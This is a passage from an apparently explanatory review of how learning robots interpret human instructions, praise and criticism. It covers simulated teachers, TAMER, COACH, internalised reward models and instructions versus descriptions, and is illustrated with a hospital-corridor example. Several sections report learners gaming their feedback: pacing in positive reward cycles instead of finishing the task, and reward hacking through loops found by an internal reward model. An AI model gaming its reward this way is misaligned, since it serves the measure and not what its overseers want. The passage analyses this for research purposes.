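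Planning also affects how much each weight changes, because the effect of a comment depends on how likely the robot was to take each route. Suppose the robot on the ward's floor has learned that the ward is worth 10 but has learned nothing about the corridors. With γ at 0.9, the red corridor is worth 9 because it is short, and the white and grey corridors are worth 7.29 each. The robot takes red on 73% of trips and each of the others on 13%. If the nurse then says "Take the white corridor", white's weight rises by 0.87, grey's falls by 0.13 and red's falls by 0.73.

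The robot now has a much lower weight for red than for grey, although the nurse mentioned neither. This inference is sensible because white and grey are equally long, so a slight preference could explain choosing white over grey. Red is much shorter, so choosing white over red requires a stronger reason. An instruction can carry information about forbidden actions after all, provided that the robot plans ahead and the forbidden action would otherwise have been tempting. The robot still takes red on 44% of trips after this one comment, against 41% for white, so the inference doesn't replace direct criticism.

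The same update also has the unwanted effect of lowering the ward's weight from 10 to 9.87. The instruction sends the robot the long way round, and one possible explanation is that reaching the ward soon isn't very important. The learner spreads the change across every weight that could explain the instruction, including some the nurse didn't mean to change. Further feedback from other places can correct this, for instance by teaching the robot to hurry when no red corridor is involved.

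Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give an example of learning from an entire path. In a 5-by-5 grid with puddles, an expert walks from the start to the goal by one of many shortest routes and stays dry. From this single walk, their method learned to give the goal the highest weight and puddles a lower weight than ground, even though the expert never stepped in a puddle. The expert might have missed the puddles by luck, but the walk is more probable if the expert avoided them on purpose. Under the learned rewards, the robot would follow this exact path about 17% of the time.

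A robot could avoid this planning by learning its policy directly, storing which action to take in each state. In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman (2015) compare copying actions in this way with learning the intention behind them and planning from it. Copying takes little computation. Planning from a learned intention works better in states the learner has never seen, but it can take a lot of computation. They found that a short planning horizon, of more than zero steps, greatly reduced the computation and still generalised better than copying. Computation matters for the Brown method because the robot solves its whole planning problem again after every comment. That is easy with 50 cells, but in a hospital with thousands of locations the nurse might have to wait for the robot to finish planning before she could see whether it had understood her.

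## How well do simulated robots learn from each kind of feedback and from mixtures?

Hsiung and colleagues tested their learning rule on a simulated robot with simulated teachers. The robot moved around a 5-by-10 grid with cells in five colours. It had to reach a cell of the goal colour without entering cells of a prohibited colour, and to learn from feedback how much reward each colour carried. Training lasted up to 100 episodes of at most 100 steps each. They repeated the training with 50 random seeds and averaged the results.

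To measure what the robot had learned, the researchers started it from each of the 50 cells and let it always take the action it valued most. *Norm violations* is the average number of prohibited cells it entered per start before it revisited a cell or ran out of new ones. *Goal success* is the share of starting cells from which it reached the goal within 50 steps.

Neither measure is enough on its own. A robot that steps back and forth between two harmless cells finishes the first test after two moves with no violations, but it makes no progress. Zero violations may also be impossible on some maps. Every cell serves as a starting point, so some tests begin on prohibited cells, and a robot that starts in the middle of a large prohibited area has to enter more prohibited cells to get out.

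### Six simulated teachers

One of the six teacher programs only instructed. Whatever the robot did, this teacher named the best action for the cell the robot had been in. The other five only evaluated, and four of these based their ratings on the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) Q(s, b)

The rating therefore depends on whose policy π the teacher uses and on the discount factor used to compute Q. Two teachers were myopic and used their own optimal policy, so their ratings did not depend on how the robot currently behaved. Two were forward-looking and used the robot's current policy. In each pair, one teacher gave the raw advantage and the other converted it to a whole number from −2 to 2 to make the ratings easier to tell apart.

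The corridor example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the staff's values are the ones used earlier (1 for white, −1 for grey, −4 for red and 10 for the ward), and a new robot waits at the lift 90% of the time and otherwise picks a corridor at random. The table gives the raw advantage of each action for a myopic teacher (γ = 0.3) and a forward-looking teacher (γ = 0.9).

| Robot's action | Myopic teacher, own optimal policy | Forward-looking teacher, robot's current policy |
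|---|---|---|
| Enter white | 0 | +4.9 |
| Enter grey | −2.0 | +2.9 |
| Enter red | −2.3 | +1.6 |
| Wait at the lift | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The myopic teacher rates each action by its advantage, which compares it with the best action. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less, so this teacher never gives praise. Since a rating of 0 changes nothing, the robot learns only from criticism. Converting the advantages to whole numbers can let the teacher give praise if the scale puts the best action at +2.

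The forward-looking teacher praises the robot for entering the forbidden red corridor because that route gets the medication to the ward, which is better than what this robot usually does.

The last teacher used what Hsiung and colleagues call *ranked path-cost*. It rated the robot's latest action, assuming the robot would behave perfectly from then on, and subtracted an extra penalty if that action broke a norm. The researchers classed this teacher as myopic because it judged only the latest action. With a large enough penalty, it would give red its lowest rating however hesitant the robot was.

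### Why forward-looking ratings led to violations

The researchers trained robots with nine discount factors, from 0.1 to 0.9, under the ranked version of the forward-looking teacher and under the path-cost teacher.

| | Forward-looking ranked advantage | Ranked path-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a high discount factor | Reaches the goal, many violations | Reaches the goal, few violations |
| Robot with a low discount factor | Hardly ever reaches the goal, few violations | Reaches the goal less often, few violations |

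Robots with a low discount factor had trouble reaching the goal under both teachers, like the myopic robot that stayed at the lift. With γ at 0.3, a goal worth 10 that the robot can reach on its sixth step adds only 0.02 to the value of the first step. A slight difference between the weights of two harmless colours can exceed that, and the robot then circles among cells of the higher-weighted colour. Under the forward-looking teacher, the myopic robots may have avoided violations more because they circled in this way than because they had learned the norm.

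The violations by robots with a high discount factor are harder to explain. Hsiung and colleagues point to a mismatch in how the teacher and robot value the future. The forward-looking teacher doesn't know the robot's discount factor and rates each action by its long-term consequences under the robot's current policy, but the robot treats the rating as the immediate consequence of its latest action. The path-cost teacher judges only the latest action, so the robot interprets that teacher's ratings roughly as intended.

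Discount factors can't fully explain this. If they did, the robots with a high discount factor should have done best under the forward-looking teacher, since their outlook was closest to the teacher's, but they were the ones that committed many violations. The dependence of the teacher's feedback on the robot's current policy seems at least as important. If the robot always takes red, the average value of its policy is the value of red, so red has an advantage of exactly 0 and the teacher doesn't criticise it. The teacher would still rate white at +3.3 if the robot tried it, so the robot can break the habit, but no criticism pushes it away from red. A path-cost teacher would keep criticising every trip.

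The experiment can't settle which of these explanations is right, because the two teachers differ in three ways. One looks far ahead, takes the robot's policy into account and has no special penalty for violations, while the other is myopic, ignores the policy and has the penalty. The penalty alone might explain the lower number of violations, since it directly targets what the researchers measured. Testing a forward-looking teacher with the same penalty would help separate the causes, as would testing a myopic teacher that takes the robot's policy into account. The published curves include neither combination, and they also omit three of the six original teachers, namely the two that gave raw advantages and the myopic one that gave ranked advantages.

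### Mixing instruction and evaluation

For the mixtures, Hsiung and colleagues combined instruction with path-cost evaluation, the more effective kind. At each step, the program gave an instruction with a fixed probability and otherwise gave an evaluation. They tested instruction probabilities of 100%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 0%.

The robots committed very few violations and reached the goal from a considerable share of starting cells. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to increase goal success. The researchers judged 70% instruction and 30% evaluation the best compromise, though they described the effect of the proportions as modest.

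The robots' planning may explain why instruction reduced violations. As in the corridor example, an instruction to take the long way round is evidence against a short cut the robot might otherwise take, and a teacher that instructs at every step gives the robot many such detours to learn from.

The figure of 70% is only a rough guide, because the researchers compared curves by eye and had no formula for how many violations a gain in goal success is worth. A hospital that worried more about its operating theatres than about late medication could accept the same results and prefer 90%. The shaded band around each curve extends a quarter of a standard deviation on either side of the average. For 50 seeds, this is roughly a 92% confidence interval for the average (the standard error is 1/√50, or about 0.14, of a standard deviation). The average is therefore reasonably precise, but individual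 robots vary far more than the band suggests, which matters to a hospital that has only one. If the robots' results follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie more than four times the band's half-width from the average.

The best proportion of instruction also depends on the learning rule. Because the robot reuses stored instructions but not evaluations, instruction probably has more than 70% of the influence when it makes up 70% of the teacher's feedback. The scale of the ratings matters too, since doubling every rating might change the best proportion even though the teacher's opinions stayed the same.

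Researchers who combine several kinds of feedback usually set the weight of each by hand, as *MAVRL* (2026) points out. The paper's method instead treats each kind as evidence about one hidden reward function, and gives each a formula for how probable the feedback would be if a particular reward function were the true one. A rating's influence then depends on how informative the formula makes it. The designer still has to get the formulas right, but they are assumptions about teachers that an experiment can check.

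Hsiung and colleagues' results support the claim that the robot learned well across a wide range of mixtures better than they support the stronger conclusion the paper draws, that robots benefit most from combined feedback. Learning well across many mixtures is still useful because teachers differ in how much they instruct, and a robot that needed exactly the right proportion would fail with most of them.

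### Feedback about whole rooms

In the grid, the teacher commented on single steps. A person who wants to keep a robot out of an operating theatre would rather name the theatre than comment on each step. In the later Brown paper, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, teachers could name such places, which made the robot learn faster and perform better.

One likely reason is that there are fewer rooms than moves to comment on. A floor with six rooms of 50 cells each has 300 cells. With four possible moves in each cell, a teacher could correct 1,200 moves, but there are only six rooms to approve or rule out.

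Planning in rooms instead of single steps also reduces how much the goal is discounted. Suppose a robot needs 30 steps to cross three rooms and reach a ward worth 10. With γ at 0.9, the ward adds only 0.47 to the value of setting out if the planner counts single steps, but 8.1 if it counts each room as one step. A planner that works with rooms could therefore avoid some of the trouble that the robots with a low discount factor had in the grid.

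The gain depends on somebody dividing the building into rooms that match the norms. Feedback about rooms works well for "Keep out of the operating theatre", but it can't express a norm about how to behave inside a room, such as not passing between a patient's bed and the monitor. A hospital robot would need feedback about both rooms and behaviour inside them, and a way to tell which one a comment refers to. If a nurse says "Not there", she could mean the room or the spot where the robot is standing.

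### How programmed teachers differ from people

The simulated teachers knew the correct reward for every colour and never made a mistake. The forward-looking ones also had access to the robot's exact policy. This makes sense for a first test, because the researchers could check what the robot had learned against a known answer. But the results show only what the learning rule can do with ideal feedback.

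The simulated teachers could also give unlimited feedback. Commenting at every step for 100 episodes of up to 100 steps could require up to 10,000 comments, which would take a person almost 14 hours at one comment every five seconds. Participants in Chi and Malle's experiments on trust taught for only 15 trials. A hospital would want to know how the robot performs after the first few dozen comments, and the mixture of feedback that looks best after long training may not be best that early.

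The programs also mixed instruction and evaluation at random, unlike the people Chi and Malle studied. A random teacher rates both good and bad actions, so the robot gets plenty of criticism. The curves for random mixtures don't show what the robot would learn from someone who mostly praises successes and answers mistakes with instructions.

A fixed proportion also rules out changing the mixture as the robot improves. Earlier systems did change it, such as IRL-TAMER, which Hsiung and colleagues mention and which learns from demonstrations first, then fine-tunes with ratings. They did not compare their robot with IRL-TAMER or with a robot whose teacher instructs early and evaluates later, so it remains unclear whether mixing instruction and evaluation throughout is better than using them in sequence.

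Finally, the robot was tested in the same small grid where it had trained, so the results don't show whether the learned weights carry over to a new place. Hsiung and colleagues leave generalisation to future work, along with human teachers and places with many context-specific norms. An easy first check would be to rearrange the coloured cells, keep the learned weights, and count the violations again without giving the robot more feedback.

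## What does praise or criticism tell the learner?

The simulated teachers in the grid computed their ratings from formulas, so Hsiung and colleagues knew exactly what a +1 meant. But a nurse who says "Good" to a robot may be offering a reward, grading the action, acknowledging an improvement or indicating what she wants. If the robot misinterprets her, it can learn something she didn't intend to teach. Researchers have designed a learning rule for each of these interpretations.

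### Praise as a reward to accumulate

The simplest approach treats praise like any other reward in reinforcement learning. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, write the value of an action for such a learner as

Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + max_π E_π[γf_{t+1} + γ²f_{t+2} + …]

where f_t is the feedback on the action at time t and the maximum covers everything the learner could do afterwards. The learner takes the action with the highest value. All the praise it can collect later therefore affects its choice, and this can lead it astray even when every comment is sensible.

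Suppose a robot stands two steps from a patient's door, where its task ends. The nurse gives +2 for each step towards the door and −1 for each step away from it, and the robot's discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight to the door earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Stepping forward and back forever earns

2 − 0.9 + 0.9² × 2 − 0.9³ + … = (2 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.8

so the robot never arrives. Researchers call this a *positive reward cycle*: a series of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain.

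The nurse could break the loop by penalizing each step back by more than 1.42, or by giving more than 4.2 for the final step. A robot with a discount factor below about 0.82 would also go straight to the door, because it would give too little weight to later praise. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) notes that a computer program can hand out rewards so that returning to an earlier position never earns a net gain. A person would have to watch for every possible detour and punish it by the right amount, which soon becomes unmanageable as tasks get longer.

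### Do people's rewards create loops?

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people online to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house and stay out of the garden. Each person saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, which together covered every tile and direction. After each move, they responded using a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers coded the responses from −1 to +1.

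Six of these moves formed a circuit up the path, back through the garden and round to the starting tile. The feedback for the circuit added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. A dog that maximised rewards over a long enough horizon could therefore have kept repeating it indefinitely. Most participants thought dogs take later rewards into account, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to receiving neither.

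Most of the 39 participants fell into two groups of 17. One group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded any move that stayed on permitted ground, even if the dog was walking along the path away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this *state training*. It creates an even easier loop, because a dog can collect rewards by pacing up and down the path. Only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward maximiser.

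In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved for five days, performed perfectly for two and then walked the circuit on the last day. The total for the circuit still averaged +0.67, but only 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total. Participants had reduced their rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, though not to zero. Their judgements of the dog's ability closely tracked its scripted competence, with an average correlation of 0.93.

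This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because participants saw the dog walk the circuit only once, at the very end, and could not change their feedback in response. In other experiments, participants could adjust their feedback as they taught. According to Ho and colleagues' 2017 review, some dogs ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and backtracked to collect more rewards, and people kept rewarding the steps the dogs were exploiting. The 2019 paper also had people teach different learning algorithms interactively, and concludes from three sets of experiments that people have a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments to communicate.

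### Praise as a sign of what the teacher wants

Ho and colleagues describe a learner that suits this kind of teaching. It treats feedback as evidence about the policy π* that the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | h_t) ∝ P(π*) Π P(f_i | s_i, a_i, π*)

Here h_t is the history of states, actions and feedback so far. The learner starts with a prior probability for each policy the teacher might want. It multiplies each prior by the probability that a teacher who wanted that policy would have given each piece of feedback in h_t, then takes the action most likely to be correct.

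Suppose the hospital robot starts by treating each corridor as equally likely to be the one the staff want, and assumes that a nurse praises the right corridor and criticises the wrong ones 90% of the time. If she criticises a trip through red, the probabilities become 47% for white, 47% for grey and 5% for red. If she then praises a trip through white, they become 89% for white, 10% for grey and 1% for red. More praise would raise the probability of white further, but the robot has no reason to seek praise for its own sake, so at the patient's door it would take both steps forward and finish the task.

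People seem to expect others to read punishment in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicates something (*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, 2021). If punishment worked only as an incentive, removing the harm should weaken it.

The formula depends on what the learner assumes about teachers. A learner that assumes teachers praise only the best move would misinterpret a state trainer who praises steps in both directions along the path. In 2015, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their simpler version of this model did not fully explain state training or the decline in rewards over time.

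### Praise as a label

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that a teacher has already considered the consequences of an action when she rates it. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), therefore learns to predict her ratings. If its prediction Ĥ(s, a) is a weighted sum of features φ(s, a), a rating h changes the weights by

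w ← w + α(h − Ĥ(s, a)) φ(s, a)

where α is the step size. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings, which amounts to using a discount factor of 0, so it can't fall into a reward loop. At the patient's door it would choose +2 over −1 at both steps.

When the teacher gives no feedback, TAMER does not change its weights, because she may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied. The agent can also explore without choosing actions at random. If it keeps taking a bad action, her criticism lowers that action's predicted rating until another action's is higher. This works less well if the teacher doesn't know about the best action.

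In an early test, people trained an agent to play Tetris. Knox and Stone (2008) report in *TAMER* that the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game and learned ten times faster than the best agents that learned on their own. People can apparently judge a Tetris move well enough that the agent needs to do much less work to find out where the move leads.

TAMER treats the rating as a target for its prediction, unlike the Brown robot's evaluation formula. If the nurse repeatedly rates a corridor at −0.25, TAMER's prediction for that corridor therefore settles at −0.25. This means TAMER can preserve a norm's strength if the nurse uses her scale consistently.

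Teachers may not be so consistent. Knox and Stone suspected that people raise their standards as an agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed how this can cause errors in a small mobile robot. The researchers first used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, which the system added together. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, so they gave it one more reward, and it drove forward.

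The same could happen in the corridors. Suppose TAMER predicts +4 for white, after four quick presses of a "good" button, and +2 for grey. The robot takes white again, and the nurse presses the button once. With a step size of 1, her praise lowers the prediction for white to +1, below the +2 for grey, so the robot switches to grey.

### People score the same action differently

Even teachers who score consistently may use different criteria. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people rated a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. A player must find three cards that are either all the same or all different in each of number, shape, colour and fill. Each board had 12 cards and only one correct set. The robot followed a fixed script of wrong answers ending in the right one.

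A wrong answer can be nearly right by including one or two cards from the correct set or by satisfying the rule in some of the four respects. The researchers fitted a linear formula to predict each person's scores from these two counts, and it accounted for 84% of the variation on average. Nine people gave significant weight only to the number of correct cards, seven only to the rule, and 20 to both.

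To see how much this mattered for learning, Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to score 10 million random boards, reduced to eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On 1,000 new boards, the networks picked the correct set 62.9% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% for the worst network to 100% for the best. Picking at random would succeed on 1.8% of boards, since eight cards allow 56 choices of three.

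Any formula with positive weights gives the correct set the highest score, so a network that predicted the scores perfectly would always win. The differences must come from how hard each set of scores is to learn. Some may be harder because a network can check the rule from the three chosen cards alone, but has to find the solution before it can count how many of the solution's cards the robot chose. Teachers who knew more about machine learning or had played Set before did not do significantly better, though with 36 people the study could only have detected fairly large differences.

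Hospital staff might differ in a similar way. After a quick, noisy delivery through the grey corridor, one nurse might give a 7 because the medication arrived, and another a 3 because the patients woke up. Both would give a delivery through the white corridor a 10. A robot that learned from the first nurse would learn a smaller difference between the corridors than one that learned from the second, and might need more ratings before it reliably chose white.

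### Praise as a comparison with recent behaviour

A nurse may praise a robot for taking grey if it usually takes red, but criticise it for the same choice if it usually takes white. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the action's advantage over the learner's current policy, like the forward-looking teachers in the grid. With the staff's values from the earlier example (8.29 for white, 6.29 for grey and 5 for red), grey has an advantage of about +1.3 for a robot that nearly always takes red and −2 for one that nearly always takes white. Praise also fades as the robot learns, because white has an advantage of 0 once the robot always takes it.

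Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f to adjust the weights θ of the policy:

θ ← θ + αf ∇ log π(a | s)

If f equals the advantage on average, these steps increase the learner's expected total reward until it reaches a local optimum. The weights don't change when the teacher gives no feedback, so a teacher can stop praising good behaviour without undoing it. The Brown robot takes the same step after an evaluation, but its weights determine the rewards it uses to plan, whereas COACH's weights determine the policy directly.

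MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's policy by having them train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants rated every step from −50 to +50. In the first two rounds, the dog went straight through the green tiles, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe route, depending on the condition. In the third round, it took the detour in every condition. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that round and the sign the advantage model predicts.

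| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

People rated the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before, which is a problem for any method that expects a fixed rating for each action. But the middle row doesn't fit the advantage model. A dog that repeats its usual detour is doing no worse than before, so its step should get a rating near 0, yet people clearly criticised it. They may have lost patience with a dog that ignored their first two rounds of feedback.

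This suggests that people, unlike an advantage teacher, would keep criticising a robot that always takes the red corridor. Their ratings seem to depend partly on the learner's habits and partly on a fixed standard, so neither COACH's nor TAMER's model of the teacher is quite right.

MacGlashan and colleagues also taught their mobile robot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of these but failed at the two that built on earlier training. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who used the techniques that COACH was designed to exploit. The comparison therefore shows what an expert can do with COACH, but gives little evidence of how well a nurse would do.

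The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, but people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so the learning algorithm, COACH, needed a rule for matching ratings to actions. It applied each rating to the action from six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. For ordinary ratings, the weight halved with about every half-second further back in time. For a special rating of +4, halving took almost four minutes, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once. Similarly, a nurse who says "Good" when a robot reaches the ward might mean the whole trip or just the way it parked.

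### Which learners can cope with which teachers?

A robot won't know in advance how its teacher uses ratings. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compared three learners under three kinds of simulated feedback. The learners were Q-learning, a standard method that accumulates rewards; TAMER; and E-COACH, a version of COACH that takes the discount factor into account. Each learner trained for 150 episodes in a 10-by-10 grid, and the researchers averaged the results of ten runs.

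| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward for the action | Learned well | Did poorly | Learned well |
| 1 for the right action, 0 for any other | Learned well | Learned well | Learned well |
| Advantage over the current policy | Learned well | Had difficulty | Learned well |

TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards because it is designed for ratings that already take the future into account. It also did poorly with advantages, but that result is less certain because Shah and colleagues note that it did well with them in other experiments.

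They also proved that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, but their proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that a learner keeps earning 1 for as long as it acts correctly. If the task ends at a goal, the learner stops earning ratings there, and the old problem of stepping back and forth can return. In the example of the patient's door, if each step forward is rated 1 and each step back 0, the discounted total of the ratings is 1.9 for walking to the door and 5.3 for stepping back and forth. E-COACH tries to increase this total, so by this measure stepping back and forth is better. The problem wasn't visible with the simulated teachers in the grid, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

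### What happens when the teacher leaves?

Children often continue a behavior after the praise for it stops, which they would have no reason to do if praise were just a reward. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues review, children who had received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards ended. Ho and colleagues suggest that people can adopt a teacher's rewards as their own.

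Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a learner that does this. While a caregiver is present, it stores her feedback and trains a neural network, the *internal social reward model*, to predict that feedback from the state and action. When she leaves, the network's predictions replace her feedback. The learner maximises the discounted total of

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

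where R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s the caregiver's feedback and R_i the internal reward. P is 1 when she is present and 0 when she is absent.

The learner had to reach a green square in a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles. The caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 for reaching it, and each move forward carried a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the square, but one with the internal model kept going as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

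The ordinary learner predictably fails once the caregiver leaves, because moving then brings a penalty and no reward, so the best policy is to stay put. A learner that stopped updating when she left would also have kept its old behaviour, and TAMER, COACH and the Brown robot all ignore silence. The stronger argument for an internal reward model is that it lets the learner keep learning in new places.

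Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested this by training the learner with one obstacle and then moving it to grids with five. Using only its internal rewards, it learned to do significantly better than a copy whose policy they had frozen. It did not differ significantly from a learner that still received the caregiver's real feedback, although a small difference might not show up in ten runs of each. In another test, the caregiver rewarded the learner when another agent reached its goal, which required the learner to move a boulder. The learner with the internal model kept helping after the caregiver left, while the learner without one stopped.

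The model needs enough feedback to work. When the researchers trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner earned more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often. The learner had found loops that earned internal reward without leading to the square. This is *reward hacking*, in which a learner improves its score on a flawed measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for.

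More data would not prevent every such loop. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver rewarded only the final result, but the dog trainers also rewarded steps along the way. A robot whose internal model perfectly predicted +2 for each step forward and −1 for each step back would keep pacing at the patient's door, because each round trip would earn it +1. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner recognise the related problem that a learner praised for moving the boulder would come to value moving boulders. They suggest that a learner needs a way to tell whether a teacher approves of an action for its own sake or for what it leads to.

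### Reading praise when the lesson is a norm

Suppose the hospital robot has been taking the red corridor and now tries the grey one for the first time. The nurse is relieved and says "Good".

| How the robot reads "Good" | What it concludes |
|---|---|
| A reward | Taking grey brings praise |
| A label | Grey deserves a high rating |
| An advantage | Grey is better than red |
| A sign of the target behaviour | Grey is the corridor the staff want |

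Only the advantage reading leads to the right result, which is that the robot moves away from red without deciding that grey is best. A later "Not that one" about grey would correct it further without contradicting the first comment. But such ratings are a poor measure of how strong a norm is, because they change with the robot's habits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) goes further and limits COACH's feedback to −1, 0 and 1, so the rating indicates only whether to make an action more or less likely. A nurse could then not express in a single comment that red is much worse than grey.

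Labels keep that information, which makes TAMER's reading attractive if the ward's staff want a graded record of what they tolerate and forbid. But the staff would have to rate the first trip through grey the same way as the hundredth, and the dog experiment suggests that people don't naturally do this. If the robot treats praise as a reward, they would also have to make sure that it can't get more reward on the way to the ward than by arriving.

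Treating praise as a sign of the target behaviour fits how people taught the dogs, but praise could mean either of two things. Half of the people in the two large groups praised the correct move, and the other half praised any permitted move. For a norm, this is the difference between a prescription and a permission. A nurse of the first type who praises the robot for taking the grey corridor wants it to go that way again, while a nurse of the second type means only that it has broken no rule. The robot could tell which type she is by taking the white corridor and seeing whether the praise continues, or the nurse could make that trip unnecessary by naming the corridor she wants.

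## What does an instruction tell the learner, and when is a description better?

A nurse who says "Take the white corridor" settles where the robot should go from the lift, but she leaves the reason open. With the ward worth 10 and γ at 0.9, as before, a trip is worth 9 through red and 7.29 through white or grey, plus the corridor's weight w. If the nurse has considered all three corridors and named the best, the robot can conclude that

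w_white ≥ w_grey and w_white ≥ w_red + 1.71

Many sets of weights meet both conditions, including the staff's own (1 for white, −1 for grey, −4 for red). Another is 2, 0 and 0, which would fit a hospital where people like to see the robot in the white corridor and nobody minds if it uses red. The robot takes white with either set, but if a bed blocks white, the staff's weights lead it through grey and the other set leads it past the operating theatres. The nurse may also have had a reason that applied only that morning, such as a wet floor, which would make her instruction a poor guide for tomorrow.

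Suppose she instead says, "Red corridors are for surgical staff only". This description doesn't specify an action, so the robot at the lift still has to choose between white and grey. But it applies to every red corridor in the building, even when a bed blocks white. The robot has to work out the consequences itself, including that it should avoid red corridors because it isn't surgical staff.

### The teacher's horizon

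Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when an instruction helps a learner more and when a description does. They used a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives that option's reward. Its choice doesn't affect which options it sees next, so the agent has to learn the rewards but doesn't have to plan ahead.

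In their version, a tourist picks mushrooms, and a guide who knows the mushrooms' values can send one message. There are nine kinds of mushroom, in three colours and three textures, and each patch contains three of them. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or solid doesn't change the value.

An instruction names one kind of mushroom. A tourist who takes it literally picks that kind if the patch has it and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is +2", and a literal tourist mostly picks whichever mushroom looks best on that feature.

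The guide accompanies the tourist to the first patch only. If the tourist visits H patches in all, the value of a message u is

U(u) = (1/H) U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) U_future(u)

where U_present is the expected reward in the first patch and U_future is the average over all 84 possible patches. H is the *horizon*, which stands for the learner's autonomy. The guide in this model is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better messages are more likely, by the same softmax rule that the Brown robot uses to choose actions.

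For example, suppose the first patch has a spotted green mushroom worth 3, a solid green one worth 2 and a striped red one worth −1. If told "Take the spotted green one", the tourist earns 3 here but averages 0.75 over all patches, because only a third of them contain that kind. If told "Green is +2", the tourist earns about 2.5 here, because they can't tell which green mushroom is better, but averages 1.28 over all patches. The table gives the value of each message for different horizons.

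| Patches visited (H) | "Take the spotted green one" | "Green is +2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.40 |

Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations covering every patch and every message. With one patch to visit, learners given instructions earned 1.75 on average, the highest possible. As the number of patches to visit grew, a guide who could use either kind of message eventually used only descriptions. Instructions were more useful when a patch had more mushrooms, because one description often can't single out the best option, as an instruction always can.

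A nurse who walks beside the robot should therefore instruct it, especially in a building with forty doors. If the robot will work alone all night, she should instead describe what matters.

### What people told the tourists

To see whether people choose in this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches. Participants picked each message from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions.

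Participants favoured instructions for tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions for tourists with more. Their preference changed much more between one and two patches than between two and four. According to the paper's main text, 96 people used both kinds of message, but its appendix lists three who only instructed and three who only described, which leaves 93.

Participants had learned from the training screens that instructions direct a tourist to one mushroom and that "teaching", the experiment's name for description, gives general information. The experiment therefore shows that people choose sensibly between the two after being told the difference. A busy nurse who hasn't been told might not think to describe anything.

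Sumers and colleagues then used the 2,772 messages to compare ways of interpreting them. A *pragmatic* listener asks which feature values would have led a guide to send this message about this patch. An instruction then becomes evidence about rewards, much as in the corridor inequalities. How far the evidence reaches depends on the guide's horizon, which the listener can infer at the same time:

P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

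Here w is the set of feature values and s is the patch. Guides with a short horizon tend to give instructions. An instruction therefore suggests that the guide was thinking mainly of the present patch, so the listener generalises from it cautiously.

The table shows each listener's average reward on a patch after one message. It also shows each listener's *regret* when it went on to learn from its own picks. Regret is the total reward lost over 25 picks compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

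| Listener | Reward after one message | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
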